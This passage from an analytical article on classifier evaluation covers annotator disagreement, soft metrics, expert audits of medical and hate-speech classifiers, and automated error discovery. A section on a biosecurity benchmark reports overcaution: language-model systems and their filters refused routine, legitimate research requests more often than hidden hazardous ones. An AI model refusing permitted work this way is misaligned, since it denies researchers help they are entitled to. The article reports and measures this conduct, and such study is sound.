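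An overall score can hide such a gap. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists had an F1 of 0.68 on all 500 X-rays and Gemini 3 had 0.66, but on the unanimous X-rays the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. However, only 6 of those 162 X-rays were positive, so a few decisions could have changed either F1 considerably, and the gap in accuracy was only 7 points. The support-device results are better evidence because nearly half of the unanimous X-rays were positive.

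Disputed cases also make it harder to compare models. Gemini 2.5 seemed better than Gemini 3 on the disputed X-rays and worse on the unanimous ones. Results on text suggest that the problem is partly sample size, and that a disputed case is still useful for evaluation, though less so than a clear one. In one collection of sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, the accuracy of four language models ranged from 0.50 to 0.61 on disputed pairs and from 0.69 to 0.89 on unanimous ones. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, and the same was true in two similar collections, apart from one tie. Each collection had more than 1,400 disputed pairs.

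### Keeping the votes in the score

If a majority label throws away information, one remedy is to score classifiers against the votes themselves. A three-to-two split then becomes a "soft label" of 0.6. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), an influential argument for treating disagreement as information, lists several metrics of this kind. The simplest is cross-entropy, for which lower is better:

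cross-entropy = −(share of "yes" votes × log of predicted probability of "yes") − (share of "no" votes × log of predicted probability of "no")

Suppose three of five radiologists say "yes" to a case, and one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 while another gives it 0.95. Measured against the majority label, their log losses are 0.51 and 0.05. Lower is better, so the second model scores far better. The first model scores better if the loss is averaged over all five votes, which gives 0.67 and 1.23.

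*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects to soft metrics in general because a classifier can match the votes without making good decisions. A hospital, for example, must either call a patient back or not, even when the votes are split 60 to 40.

Evaluators can meet this objection by scoring the decision but sharing out the credit. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, does this for comments that three to six people had labelled. If k of N annotators called a comment anti-immigrant, its soft label in one version of the method is

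q = (k + 1) / (N + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a few votes from implying certainty, so three votes out of five give 0.57 and five out of five give 0.86. If the classifier flags the first comment, the result counts as 0.57 of a true positive and 0.43 of a false positive. If it doesn't, the result counts as 0.57 of a false negative and 0.43 of a true negative. Precision, recall and F1 follow from the totals as usual.

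AUC has a probabilistic version too. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* defines it with pᵢ as the probability that case i is positive, for instance its share of "yes" votes:

soft AUC = [sum of pⱼ × (1 − pᵢ) over all pairs in which case j outscores case i] / [(sum of all p) × (sum of all (1 − p))]

Every case now counts partly as a positive and partly as a negative. For example, four X-rays listed from the highest score to the lowest might have 5, 2, 3 and 0 "yes" votes out of 5. By majority vote, the first and third are positive. One of the four positive-negative pairs is in the wrong order, so the ordinary AUC is 0.75, and swapping the middle two X-rays would raise it to 1. The same swap would raise the soft AUC only from 0.79 to 0.84, so misordering two X-rays that differ by one vote lowers the score by 0.05 instead of 0.25. A perfect ordering no longer scores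 1, so a soft AUC isn't comparable with an ordinary one.

The researchers tried this with classifiers built on four image-recognition networks, on photographs of skin lesions and on chest X-rays. The top-ranked network often changed when they replaced ordinary metrics with soft ones. Rankings by soft metrics were also more stable when they resampled the annotations. But student groups had labelled the skin lesions, so some of the disagreement among those labels may reflect inexperience. The paper leaves open whether the classifiers that rank higher on soft metrics would be better for patients.

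Majority labels can also make a model overconfident on borderline cases when developers use them to correct its confidence. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, demonstrate this on artificial data with three groups of points. Two groups are clear-cut. In the third, 70% of annotators would choose one class and 30% another, so the majority label is always the first class. The researchers applied temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant chosen to fit the labels. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the full range of opinion. The correction had pushed the model towards certainty on the third group, where 30% of annotators would disagree with it, and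 a check against majority labels alone would have shown only an improvement.

Fitting the correction to the votes solves much of this. In tests on photographs, sentence pairs and two sets of skin images, the best method reduced the error against the full range of opinion by 55% to 87% compared with temperature scaling, although the votes on the skin images were simulated. One randomly chosen annotation per case worked as well as the full set of votes, because over many cases like those in the third group, a random annotator picks the first class 70% of the time, while the majority label is always that class. A hospital with only one opinion per X-ray could therefore calibrate its software, though it would not learn which X-rays are disputed.

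### The disagreement deconvolution

Soft labels treat every vote as a considered opinion, but people also misread questions, click the wrong button or change their minds. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove these slips before scoring by judging classifiers against each annotator's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked the same question many times.

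The method uses cases that the same person labelled twice. If an annotator departs from their primary label with probability f, their two answers will differ when exactly one of them is a departure, so

rate of self-disagreement = 2f(1 − f)

On a set of online comments about which annotators were nearly evenly split, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes f about 0.18. For a question with two answers, the method then adjusts the observed votes:

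adjusted share = (observed share − f) / (1 − 2f)

A comment that 60% of annotators called toxic ends up at about 65%. If f is larger than the minority's share, that share drops to zero and the result is the same as a majority vote. The researchers then draw new labels from the adjusted shares and compute any ordinary metric on them.

The comments came from a collection of 1.8 million that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, had assembled for training toxicity classifiers. Gordon and colleagues tested one real model, whose AUC fell from 0.973 to 0.726 after adjustment and whose recall fell from 0.827 to 0.499. This supports their claim that ordinary metrics greatly overstate how often people would agree with such a classifier. It is a fairer comparison than the one they use to summarise their result, a correction of the AUC from 0.95 to 0.73, because those two numbers belong to different classifiers.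 The 0.95 is the ordinary AUC of the best published model, while the 0.73 is the adjusted AUC of an imaginary "oracle" that always predicts the majority label and would have an ordinary AUC of 1.

The oracle's accuracy is the highest that any classifier could reach, but its AUC is not, although they describe it that way. The oracle gives every comment either a 0 or a 1, so it can't rank a comment that 40% of people found toxic above one that nobody did. A classifier with graded scores could, and might exceed 0.73. That figure also depends on how one estimates f. A second method, which predicts each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, gives 0.81.

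The adjustment mattered far less for tasks with clearer answers. With the adjustment, the oracle was still 99.7% accurate at choosing the right sense of a word and 91.1% accurate at naming objects in small photographs, but only 62.6% accurate at judging the credibility of articles about climate. In a check on 577 comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, the method moved the AUC only about a third of the way towards the value computed from the annotators' most frequent answers, so most of the effect of their slips remained.

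### Reporting by level of agreement

Elangovan and colleagues doubt that a better metric can make up for a test set with many disputed labels. They recommend reporting results separately for each level of agreement whenever the experts' own scores are not high. Alongside these results, they recommend giving the number of cases, the share of positives and the number of opinions per case. This needs no new formula, but it does require several labels for each case.

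Results for skin disease are similar. *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences* (Rikhye, 2024) counts an answer as correct if the reference diagnosis is among the first three suggestions. In one dataset, software scored 0.82 and dermatologists 0.92 on cases where a panel of three had all agreed. Where all three had disagreed, software scored 0.63 and dermatologists 0.62. In the other dataset, the dermatologists' lead shrank from 23 points when the panel agreed to 11 when all three disagreed.

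Splitting the results also shows where a change in training helps. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), training on soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 points of accuracy on an image set with many ambiguous items, beyond the gain from correcting the labels. The gains were smaller on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose original labels were reliable.

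Gordon and colleagues object to dropping disputed cases from an evaluation because the classifier will still be used on such cases. Reporting only the unanimous cases gives the cleanest comparison, but it could also hide a failure. If radiologists tend to disagree about hairline fractures, a test restricted to unanimous X-rays would leave out most of those fractures, and a classifier that misses them would still score very well.

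### Which disputes can evidence settle?

Critics of the strong view reply that many disputes have an ordinary cause and a correct answer. A pacemaker is either in the patient's chest or not, so when radiologists split three to two on support devices, some of them have probably overlooked something or understood the question differently. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) sorts the causes of bad or conflicting labels by where they arise and matches each with remedies.

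| Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or remove their labels |
| The instructions do not settle the case | Improve the instructions or redefine the classes |
| The data do not contain enough information | Process the data again or remove the case |
| The answer depends on values, beliefs or assumptions | Improve the instructions or redefine the classes |

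Annotators can resolve some of these disputes by reviewing them. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments labelled in context, annotators reviewed the comments on which they had differed. Before the review, they had all given the same answer on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and set aside differences where they accepted both answers as right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disputes came from different readings of a comment, and the annotators usually recognised the other reading as valid. This supports both sides, since discussion removed many disputes and those that remained were mostly the kind that the strong view describes.

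In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed physicians' judgments of whether a chatbot's answers to health questions met set criteria. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked context or was unclearly worded, compared with 13.4% of cases in which medicine has no settled answer and 13.2% of cases with neither problem. This suggests that fuller questions would prevent some disagreements. But the categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and no physician judged the same case twice, so it is impossible to tell slips from stable differences of opinion.

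Stutz, Webster and colleagues (2023) draw a related distinction for skin disease in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*. More or better annotators can reduce uncertainty caused by unreliable labelling, but they generally can't reduce uncertainty caused by a photograph with too little information, and neither can adjudication.

A reviewer who only looks at the same image again adds just one more vote. A reviewer who obtains a CT scan or a tissue sample adds evidence that the original panel did not have, and one who points to a tube that two colleagues overlooked will probably change their minds. Such evidence won't help settle a dispute about where "mild" begins or whether a joke is toxic. Someone has to choose a definition, and the classifier's score will partly depend on that choice.

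When a dispute remains, the test set can record it. For software that reads figures from financial documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that evaluators keep the original annotations alongside the adjudicated result. If a field is impossible to settle, it recommends labelling the field with a set of acceptable values or as "ambiguous". Evaluators can then report how many fields are ambiguous and how often the software rightly declines to answer. A classifier that always gives an answer would do badly on the second measure, even if its guesses matched the majority.

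## Whether experts find errors that the scores missed

The best-known evidence for expert review concerns errors about plain facts, such as whether a patient has a chest drain, rather than questions experts can dispute, such as where "mild" begins. Since anyone can compute a metric, it is useful to ask what an engineer with the same test set would have found in each audit without a specialist.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

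In 2019, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited a classifier that recognises 14 conditions in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, close to the published figure for the same kind of model. A radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothorax patients the classifier missed had no chest drain. The team then labelled the test set for drains and scored the classifier separately on patients with and without them.

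| Pneumothorax X-rays | Share | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a chest drain | 80% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a chest drain | 20% | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The AUCs for pneumothorax X-rays with and without a drain do not average exactly to the published overall AUC of 0.87. If the classifier had to tell both groups from the same X-rays without pneumothorax, the overall AUC should be 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.77 = 0.91. The 80% share of pneumothorax X-rays with a drain may explain the difference. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) used annotations of the same collection in which 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax X-rays in the test set (63%) have a drain. With that share, the average is 0.88. The two test sets may differ, so this is only a guess.

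The precision figures probably exaggerate the gap. Pneumothoraces without drains were a quarter as common as those with drains, and that alone lowers precision. If the team counted the same false alarms against both groups, a classifier that caught an equal share of each would have had a precision of 0.90 on cases with drains and 0.69 on cases without. Most of the drop to 0.60 could then come from the difference in group size.

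AUC does not have this problem, and a fall from 0.94 to 0.77 is large. The fall doesn't prove that the classifier was using drains as a clue, because untreated collapsed lungs might also be harder to see. Either way, the classifier was much worse at finding a potentially fatal condition in untreated patients than its overall score suggested.

As with the handwritten letters, no metric could have revealed this without a label, here one for drains. People without medical training later added that label to the pneumothorax X-rays in this collection, so the radiologist contributed the idea, not the labelling.

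The classifier of 2019 is long out of date, but many newer ones have the same weakness. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six models that had learned from medical images paired with text. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve and adjusted it for the share of positives, so that a group with fewer positives would not score worse for that reason alone:

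adjusted area = 1 − log(area under the precision-recall curve) / log(share of positives)

The metric is about 0 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ordering. Five of the six models scored higher on pneumothoraces with drains than on those without, by 0.09 to 0.30. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which had an AUC of only 0.45 for pneumothorax on another collection, so its score could hardly drop on cases without drains.

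Pedersen and colleagues found a much smaller gap. They trained a simple classifier on top of one of those six models, MedCLIP, and its AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. The smaller gap may not be an improvement, because their comparison was probably different. Their drain group appears to include 10,494 X-rays that show a drain and no pneumothorax. When every X-ray in a group shows a drain, a classifier cannot use the drain to tell which patients have a pneumothorax, so even one that relied heavily on drains would gain nothing from them in that group.

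The drain labels in that study are also doubtful. For patients without pneumothorax, the labels came from software, which reported a drain in 46% of the X-rays. That seems high, and the software also missed some drains. The researchers published five odd images they had found while looking through their data. Three were X-rays with a visible drain and the label "no drain", one was plain grey, and one, from a second collection, was a skull labelled with lung diseases. A person without medical training could spot the skull by looking at the images.

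### A low score that mattered little

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also studied a collection of bone and joint X-rays with only two labels, "normal" and "abnormal". A radiologist had reviewed the images and recorded the kind of abnormality each one showed. The team trained a classifier on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.91 overall, 0.98 for X-rays showing metal hardware and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease, the wear that comes with age.

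By AUC alone, this failure is as bad as the one on untreated pneumothorax, and it affects more cases, since degenerative disease made up about 43% of the abnormal ones. But the team thought it unlikely to matter clinically, because the disease is rarely an important or unexpected finding and seldom leads to rapid complications. An engineer with the subgroup labels could have computed the AUC of 0.76, and might then have worked for months on a problem that probably has little clinical importance.

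The radiologist's second look also suggested a cause of the low AUC for degenerative disease. Only 60% of the X-rays with degenerative disease had the label "abnormal", compared with 92% of those with fractures. The team suspects that radiologists leave minor findings out of their reports, which would make labels taken from clinical practice least accurate for the conditions doctors care about least. A classifier trained on such labels is given many worn joints marked as normal, which partly explains the low AUC, although the signs of wear can also be faint.

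### The hip-fracture audit

The hip-fracture classifier started with a much better score. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues gave the classifier and five radiologists the same 400 X-rays, half of them with fractures. The classifier's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The main comparison counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a no, which put the radiologists at a slight disadvantage. When the team counted such answers as a yes, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. Either way, a hospital that saw only these numbers would have had little reason to examine the classifier further.

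At its operating point, the classifier made ten errors on the 400 X-rays, nine of them missed fractures. A radiologist read all ten and noticed abnormal bones, which the prepared list had left out. Six of the 400 X-rays showed severe deformities or Paget's disease, which disturbs the internal structure of bone. The classifier got three of these six wrong, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

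The radiologist also found that the classifier had missed a fracture whose pieces had moved well apart, a kind that people can easily see. Heat maps of the classifier's attention suggested that it relied on a smooth curve along the inner side of the hip, which radiologists also check. In this patient, the broken pieces may have lined up to look like that curve. The team gave this explanation little weight because it rests on a single case.

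AUC did not reveal this error, however. The classifier's AUC was 1.000, to three decimal places, on both moderately and severely displaced fractures. The missed fracture must therefore have scored higher than nearly all the healthy hips, yet it still fell below the threshold of 0.62. An evaluator who broke AUC down by severity would have concluded that the classifier was perfect on displaced fractures. Recall would have shown one miss among 56 or 74 cases, which also looks harmless. Recognizing that this was a strange fracture to miss took someone who reads X-rays.

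Using a list of fracture types that a radiologist had prepared in advance, the team found nothing they considered odd. But the 400 X-rays included only nine subtle fractures. Subtle fractures were the only group, by type of fracture, age or sex, in which the radiologists did better than the classifier, with an AUC of 0.982 against 0.964. The prepared list did expose a weakness when there were enough cases. The 2019 paper had tested the classifier on 643 fractures and found a recall of 98.1% overall, but 90.0% on subtle fractures and 91.1% on one type of fracture through the neck of the thigh bone.

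The team found the most serious practical problem without reading any errors, by running the classifier on 81 X-rays from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. AUC hardly changed, at 0.980, but recall at the chosen threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, so the classifier missed ten of the 40 fractures. The team judged that this would make the classifier unusable in the new hospital. To raise recall to 97.4%, they had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%.

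Doctors had to label the Stanford X-rays, but an engineer could then have found the drop in recall from a confusion matrix. This supports relying on metrics, provided that evaluators report recall at the operating point as well as AUC. It took a radiologist to recognize the trouble with abnormal bones and the strangeness of the missed fracture.

### Errors that turn out to be wrong labels

More recent medical reviews have often found that the classifier was right and the label was wrong. In *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Acute Heart Failure* (2025), a thoracic radiologist reviewed the 126 errors made by a classifier that detects heart failure on chest CT scans with an AUC of 0.87. The radiologist disagreed with the label, which came from the original radiology report, in 48 cases (38%). Half of these had been counted as false positives, although the patients did have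 heart failure.

In this study, too, an ordinary metric, recall, revealed an important problem that AUC did not. At the chosen threshold, the classifier missed 53% of the women and 46% of the men labeled with heart failure. Some of those labels were wrong, but a recall of about one half is a warning sign even without a radiologist's review.

The share of wrong labels can be higher still. *In-Domain Supervised Pathology Report Classification* (2026) describes a classifier that picks out pathology reports with findings that must be reported. It had only 478 false negatives on 418,516 reports. The researchers read 30 of these at random and found nothing reportable in 26. The other four were rare kinds of case. They also read 30 of the 25,448 false positives, and nine clearly contained reportable findings. They call these checks "not rigorous", but a more systematic review gave similar results.

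Reading a classifier's apparent misses may be worth a specialist's time even if most of them are bad labels. For *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Prostate Cancer Diagnosis for Reduced Use of Immunohistochemistry* (2025), a pathologist re-examined all 22 biopsy slides on which a classifier had apparently missed cancer, without seeing the earlier diagnosis. A second pathologist then joined the review, and they used specially stained slides where these were available. They agreed that most of the 22 did not meet the criteria for a definite diagnosis of cancer, but three were high-grade cancers with an unusual appearance.

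Each of the 22 slides counts as one false negative, whether it holds a doubtful millimetre of tissue or an aggressive tumour. Anyone with the recorded grades could have picked out the three high-grade cancers. The pathologists also noted that these cancers looked unusual, which suggests collecting slides of similar cancers for the next test.

The same mixture of bad labels and real failures occurs in text. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that sort reviews into positive and negative. The classifiers' macro-F1 was between 87 and 94 out of 100 on one collection of Amazon product reviews and two of film reviews. From each collection, the researchers sampled 60 reviews that all of the classifiers had got wrong. Eight evaluators, four from linguistics and four from computer science, judged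 the reviews, with four assigned to each. They decided whether the model or the label was at fault and chose a reason from a list.

| Collection | Model at fault | Label at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon products | 50% | 33% |
| Films (Pang) | 65% | 16.7% |
| Films (Vader) | almost 80% | 6.7% |

In the remaining cases, the evaluators could not agree or did not know. The Amazon labels came from customers' star ratings, with four or five stars counting as positive, which helps explain why so many were wrong. One "positive" review complained that a rope "completely broke off after a couple of months". These percentages apply only to reviews where every classifier disagreed with the label, a group likely to contain many wrong labels. The evaluators could also see both the label and the model's answer.

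The reasons for the real failures differed by subject. In 30% of the Amazon sample, the customer had mixed praise with complaints and neither dominated. Film critics were more often sarcastic. When the evaluators examined the reviews whose wording should have been enough for the model, comparisons and contrasts accounted for 54.6% of the Amazon cases. In one of the film collections, a third required knowledge of a director, a film or an event. Macro-F1 doesn't show these causes, but a developer could act on them, for example by adding a sarcasm detector.

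The evaluators' training made little difference, since linguists blamed the model and the label in about the same proportions as computer scientists did. Most adults can tell whether a customer liked a product. Careful readers may be enough for this kind of text, and a developer can reserve specialists for material that non-specialists would misread.

### Tests that practitioners helped to write

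In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) drew on specialist knowledge of hate speech without asking anyone to read a classifier's errors. They interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that monitor online hate or support its victims. Few of the interviewees had a technical background, but they knew from their work what moderation systems get wrong, and most had been targets of hate themselves.

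The researchers used the interviews and a review of earlier studies to list 59 abilities that a good classifier should have. They kept 29 that they could test with short English texts and clear answers. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful. For each ability they wrote a set of examples, usually by inserting the name of a group into a template. Each non-hateful example was a slightly altered hateful one. Five trained annotators labelled every example, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.93, and the researchers dropped the doubtful examples and others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

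They tested two versions of BERT, a language model that was then close to the state of the art, each trained on a different collection of tweets. They also tested Perspective, a commercial service from Google's Jigsaw. The table gives the percentage of examples that each of the three classified correctly.

| Kind of text | Correct answer | BERT, first version | BERT, second version | Perspective |
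|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct threat against a group | Hateful | 87.2 | 75.9 | 100.0 |
| Swearing without hate | Not hateful | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Slur reclaimed by the group it targets | Not hateful | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 |
| Hateful statement negated ("No … deserves to die") | Not hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 |
| Hateful remark quoted in order to condemn it | Not hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 |

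On ordinary test sets, the two BERT models had macro-F1 scores of 70.8 and 70.3. These scores were low enough to suggest a problem, but they did not reveal that the models would flag most examples of people arguing against hate. SiftNinja, a commercial classifier, had the opposite fault and caught only 9.0% of the hateful examples.

These findings are partly due to the interviewees. Several of them had complained that systems remove posts that quote abuse in order to object to it, which led to the tests of such "counter speech". The weakness with negation, however, was already known from earlier research. Röttger and colleagues needed only a template and a list of groups to find that the first BERT model correctly recognised 34.9% of texts about women, compared with 69.1% to 73.9% for six other groups.

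HateCheck's test sentences are invented and about nine words long, so they cannot show how often a classifier fails on a real platform. Röttger and colleagues stress that passing a test shows only that one particular weakness is absent, and they want developers to use HateCheck alongside ordinary test sets. Anyone can run the tests on a new classifier in minutes, which is an advantage over reading through its errors. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten more languages.

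Later audits suggest that the weaknesses of the 2020 models persist in newer systems. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) found that commercial moderation services still remove too much counter speech and too many reclaimed slurs. For *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), members of the affected communities labelled reclaimed and derogatory uses of three slurs. The researchers then tested four general-purpose language models, four systems built for moderation, and Perspective. None reliably agreed with the community members, and all did worst on language that Black communities have reclaimed. Similarly, three of the four classifiers tested in HateCheck had misclassified all 19 of its examples of one such word.

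Community membership serves a similar purpose here to a medical degree, since an outsider who labelled these posts might well make the same mistakes as the classifier.

### Filters for self-harm and biological misuse

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct specialist review of a safety filter. The study examined Ash, a chatbot for psychological support. A separate classifier checks Ash's conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers had a language model read 20,000 real conversations four times each, looking for the same signs. Clinicians then read the conversations that the language model had flagged but the classifier had not.

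| | September 2025 | December 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Flagged by the language model | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, also caught by the safety classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as a genuine risk | 45 | 35 | 80 |

(In September one flag in four readings was enough, and in December it took three, which is why the second batch is smaller.)

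The clinicians confirmed 80 risky conversations that the safety classifier had missed. Even if all 456 conversations it flagged were truly risky, it found at most 85% (456/536) of the risky conversations in this set. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and its urgency, and the classifier did not flag the messages the user later wrote only in that code. The chatbot itself offered a crisis line or similar help in 77 of the 80 cases, so the classifier's miss had no immediate consequence in those, but it offered no such help in the other three, which involved self-harm.

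Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash, though they did publish these misses. Clinicians were needed to say which flags were real, but they had a great deal of help from the language model and could hardly have found 80 misses by reading at random. They read a separate random sample of 600 conversations without knowing the software's decisions, and found six with signs of risk. At a rate of 80 in 20,000, such a sample would contain two or three of the classifier's misses, too few to show a pattern.

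In biology, specialists have tested filters that block dangerous requests to language models. Fourteen experts in the life sciences wrote the 107 tasks in *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 61 came from published research and 46 were fictional requests with a hidden hazard. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a cobra toxin, as in antivenom development. One hazardous task is a request for help producing a protein that can be identified as toxic only from the attached file.

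Across 16 combinations of model and software, the systems refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused legitimate research more often than hidden hazards. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which can block a request before the model processes it. For GPT-5.5, the filter stopped 40% of the routine tasks and the model itself declined only 4%. Systems that refused more of one kind of task also refused more of the other (correlation 0.91), as one would expect if the filters react to words such as "pathogen" regardless of the request's purpose.

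The experts made this result likely by choosing routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and keeping such words out of the hazardous ones. An ordinary mix of requests would probably show a smaller gap. Wintermute and colleagues also say that refusing a routine task is not always a mistake, since a provider may reasonably choose to be strict. But it takes a biologist to write requests that look more or less dangerous than they are, and a test set without both kinds would not show what the filters respond to.

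### "False positives" that the users wanted

Specialists sometimes tell developers that an error in the confusion matrix is not an error. Counterdata Network's *Beyond Accuracy*, a post on a Northeastern University site, describes a classifier for Pregnancy Justice, an American legal advocacy organisation that tracks criminal cases against people over pregnancy, miscarriage, birth or abortion. Each week the classifier picks out news articles that may be about such cases, and the organisation's staff mark them as relevant or not.

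A "false positive rate" of nearly 40% alarmed the developers, and they set out to reduce it. They retrained the classifier on the staff's own labels, which taught it words that were common in real news but missing from the first training set, such as "midwives". They tried larger language models, which brought small gains but needed many times as much computation. They also tried a higher threshold, which removed irrelevant articles but lost some relevant ones. When they presented this last option to the staff, they learned that the staff wanted the false positives, because articles about neighbouring policy debates and other criminal justice issues helped them follow the wider context of their work.

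Part of the alarm came from a mix-up over terms. The post explains the 40% as two out of every five articles returned, which is 1 minus precision, not the false positive rate of a ROC curve. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 articles are relevant, and the classifier returns 50 articles, 30 of them relevant. Then 20/50 = 40% of what the staff see is irrelevant, but the false positive rate is 20/950, or about 2%. A random selection in this example would be 95% irrelevant, yet the developers thought their model "barely better than random chance". The post also gives later "false positive rates" of about 10% without saying which definition they follow.

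This is one organisation's experience as its developers describe it, and nobody measured how useful the extra articles were. The staff presumably would not want football results. Still, no metric could have shown what they thought of the extra articles. The cost formula used for the X-rays can easily account for their opinion by giving some false alarms a cost of zero or even a benefit, but only after somebody has asked them.

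### The missing comparison

These cases show that specialists can find failures that the reported scores did not reveal. They are much weaker evidence that specialists find errors good metrics would miss, because the reported metrics were often poor ones. The reported score was an AUC for the pneumothorax classifier and a macro-F1 for the sentiment classifiers. In the study of Ash, the safety classifier had no published recall for the clinicians' findings to contradict. A review that finds nothing new is also less likely to become a paper.

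Few studies evaluate the same classifier with both specialists and a well-chosen set of metrics. The hip-fracture audit comes closest. It included subgroup scores, a test at a second hospital and a radiologist's reading of the errors. But the same radiologist had also written the list of fracture types for the subgroup scores, so the audit cannot show what engineers would have found on their own. A fair comparison would give two separate teams the same classifier and the same number of hours. One team would have every metric it wanted and all the recorded subgroups, and the other would have specialists and the individual cases. Each would list the failures it suspected, and a third group would check them all on new cases.

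## Whether software can take the expert's place

The comparison of two teams would also work with software in place of the engineers. The software and the specialists would need to examine the same classifier, since different classifiers have different weaknesses. They would also need the same cases, since a program that searches 22,000 X-rays has more chances to find something than a radiologist who reads 400. Someone would then have to check every reported pattern on new cases. Otherwise the side that reported more patterns would win, and software can report almost any number. Studies so far cover parts of this comparison. Some test whether software helps people notice what a classifier's errors have in common, and others test whether it can judge individual answers as a specialist would.

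### Clusters of X-rays

In their 2019 paper, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried to use software to find the subgroups that a radiologist had already identified. They took the vectors that the classifier had computed for all the test X-rays of one class, such as pneumothorax, and grouped them with k-means, a standard method that assigns each vector to the nearest of k centres and moves the centres until the clusters settle. For each k from 2 to 5, they picked the two clusters of more than 100 X-rays whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart.

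| Subgroup | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax with a chest drain | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Abnormal bone X-rays with metal hardware | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Abnormal bone X-rays with degenerative disease | 12% | 8% | 43% |

Clustering worked well for pneumothorax. A radiologist comparing the two clusters would soon notice that only one was full of drains. Clustering failed for the bone X-rays, even though the classifier did much better on those with hardware than on those with degenerative disease.

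The last row is odd because both clusters contain far less degenerative disease than the class as a whole. If the 43% describes the same X-rays, most of the worn joints must have been in clusters that the selection rule did not pick, so the clustering may have partly isolated them.

The team had tuned the method only coarsely, and newer methods are more sophisticated. But the test was easier than a real search, because the researchers knew which subgroups to look for. In a real search, someone has to work out what the members of a cluster share.

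### What people see in the groups

Johnson and colleagues tested this last step in 2023. They trained a classifier to detect everyday objects in photographs, then ran Domino and PlaneSpot on its results for five objects: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each method produced four groups per object. For comparison, they also made groups of randomly chosen errors, for a total of 60 groups.

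Fifteen participants saw 12 groups each, four from each source, without knowing where a group came from. Three participants saw each group. For each group, a participant looked at 20 photographs, with the classifier's misses outlined in red, and described the kind of photograph on which the classifier seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". The participant also marked which of the 20 photographs fitted the description and rated how hard it had been to write.

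This produced 180 descriptions. To test each one, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, and kept up to 40 that actually matched. A description counted as correct if the classifier's recall on these was more than 20 points lower than on 100 typical photographs of the object. The researchers excluded 44 descriptions because they found fewer than 15 matching photographs for each, which left 136.

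| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Correct descriptions, main check | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Correct, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% |
| Correct, with a different search for matching photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% |

In the main check, only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The researchers added the other two checks because CLIP tends to pick clear, typical pictures. The classifier found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical, but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. The share of descriptions that were correct was 37%, 51% or 68%, depending on the check, but the three sources ranked in the same order each time. The matching photographs also appear to have come from the test set that the software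 had already searched, so the checks did not use entirely new data.

Descriptions that fitted more of the photographs in a group were hardly more likely to be correct. The rank correlation between the number of matching photographs and correctness was 0.06. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all the descriptions based on PlaneSpot and Domino.

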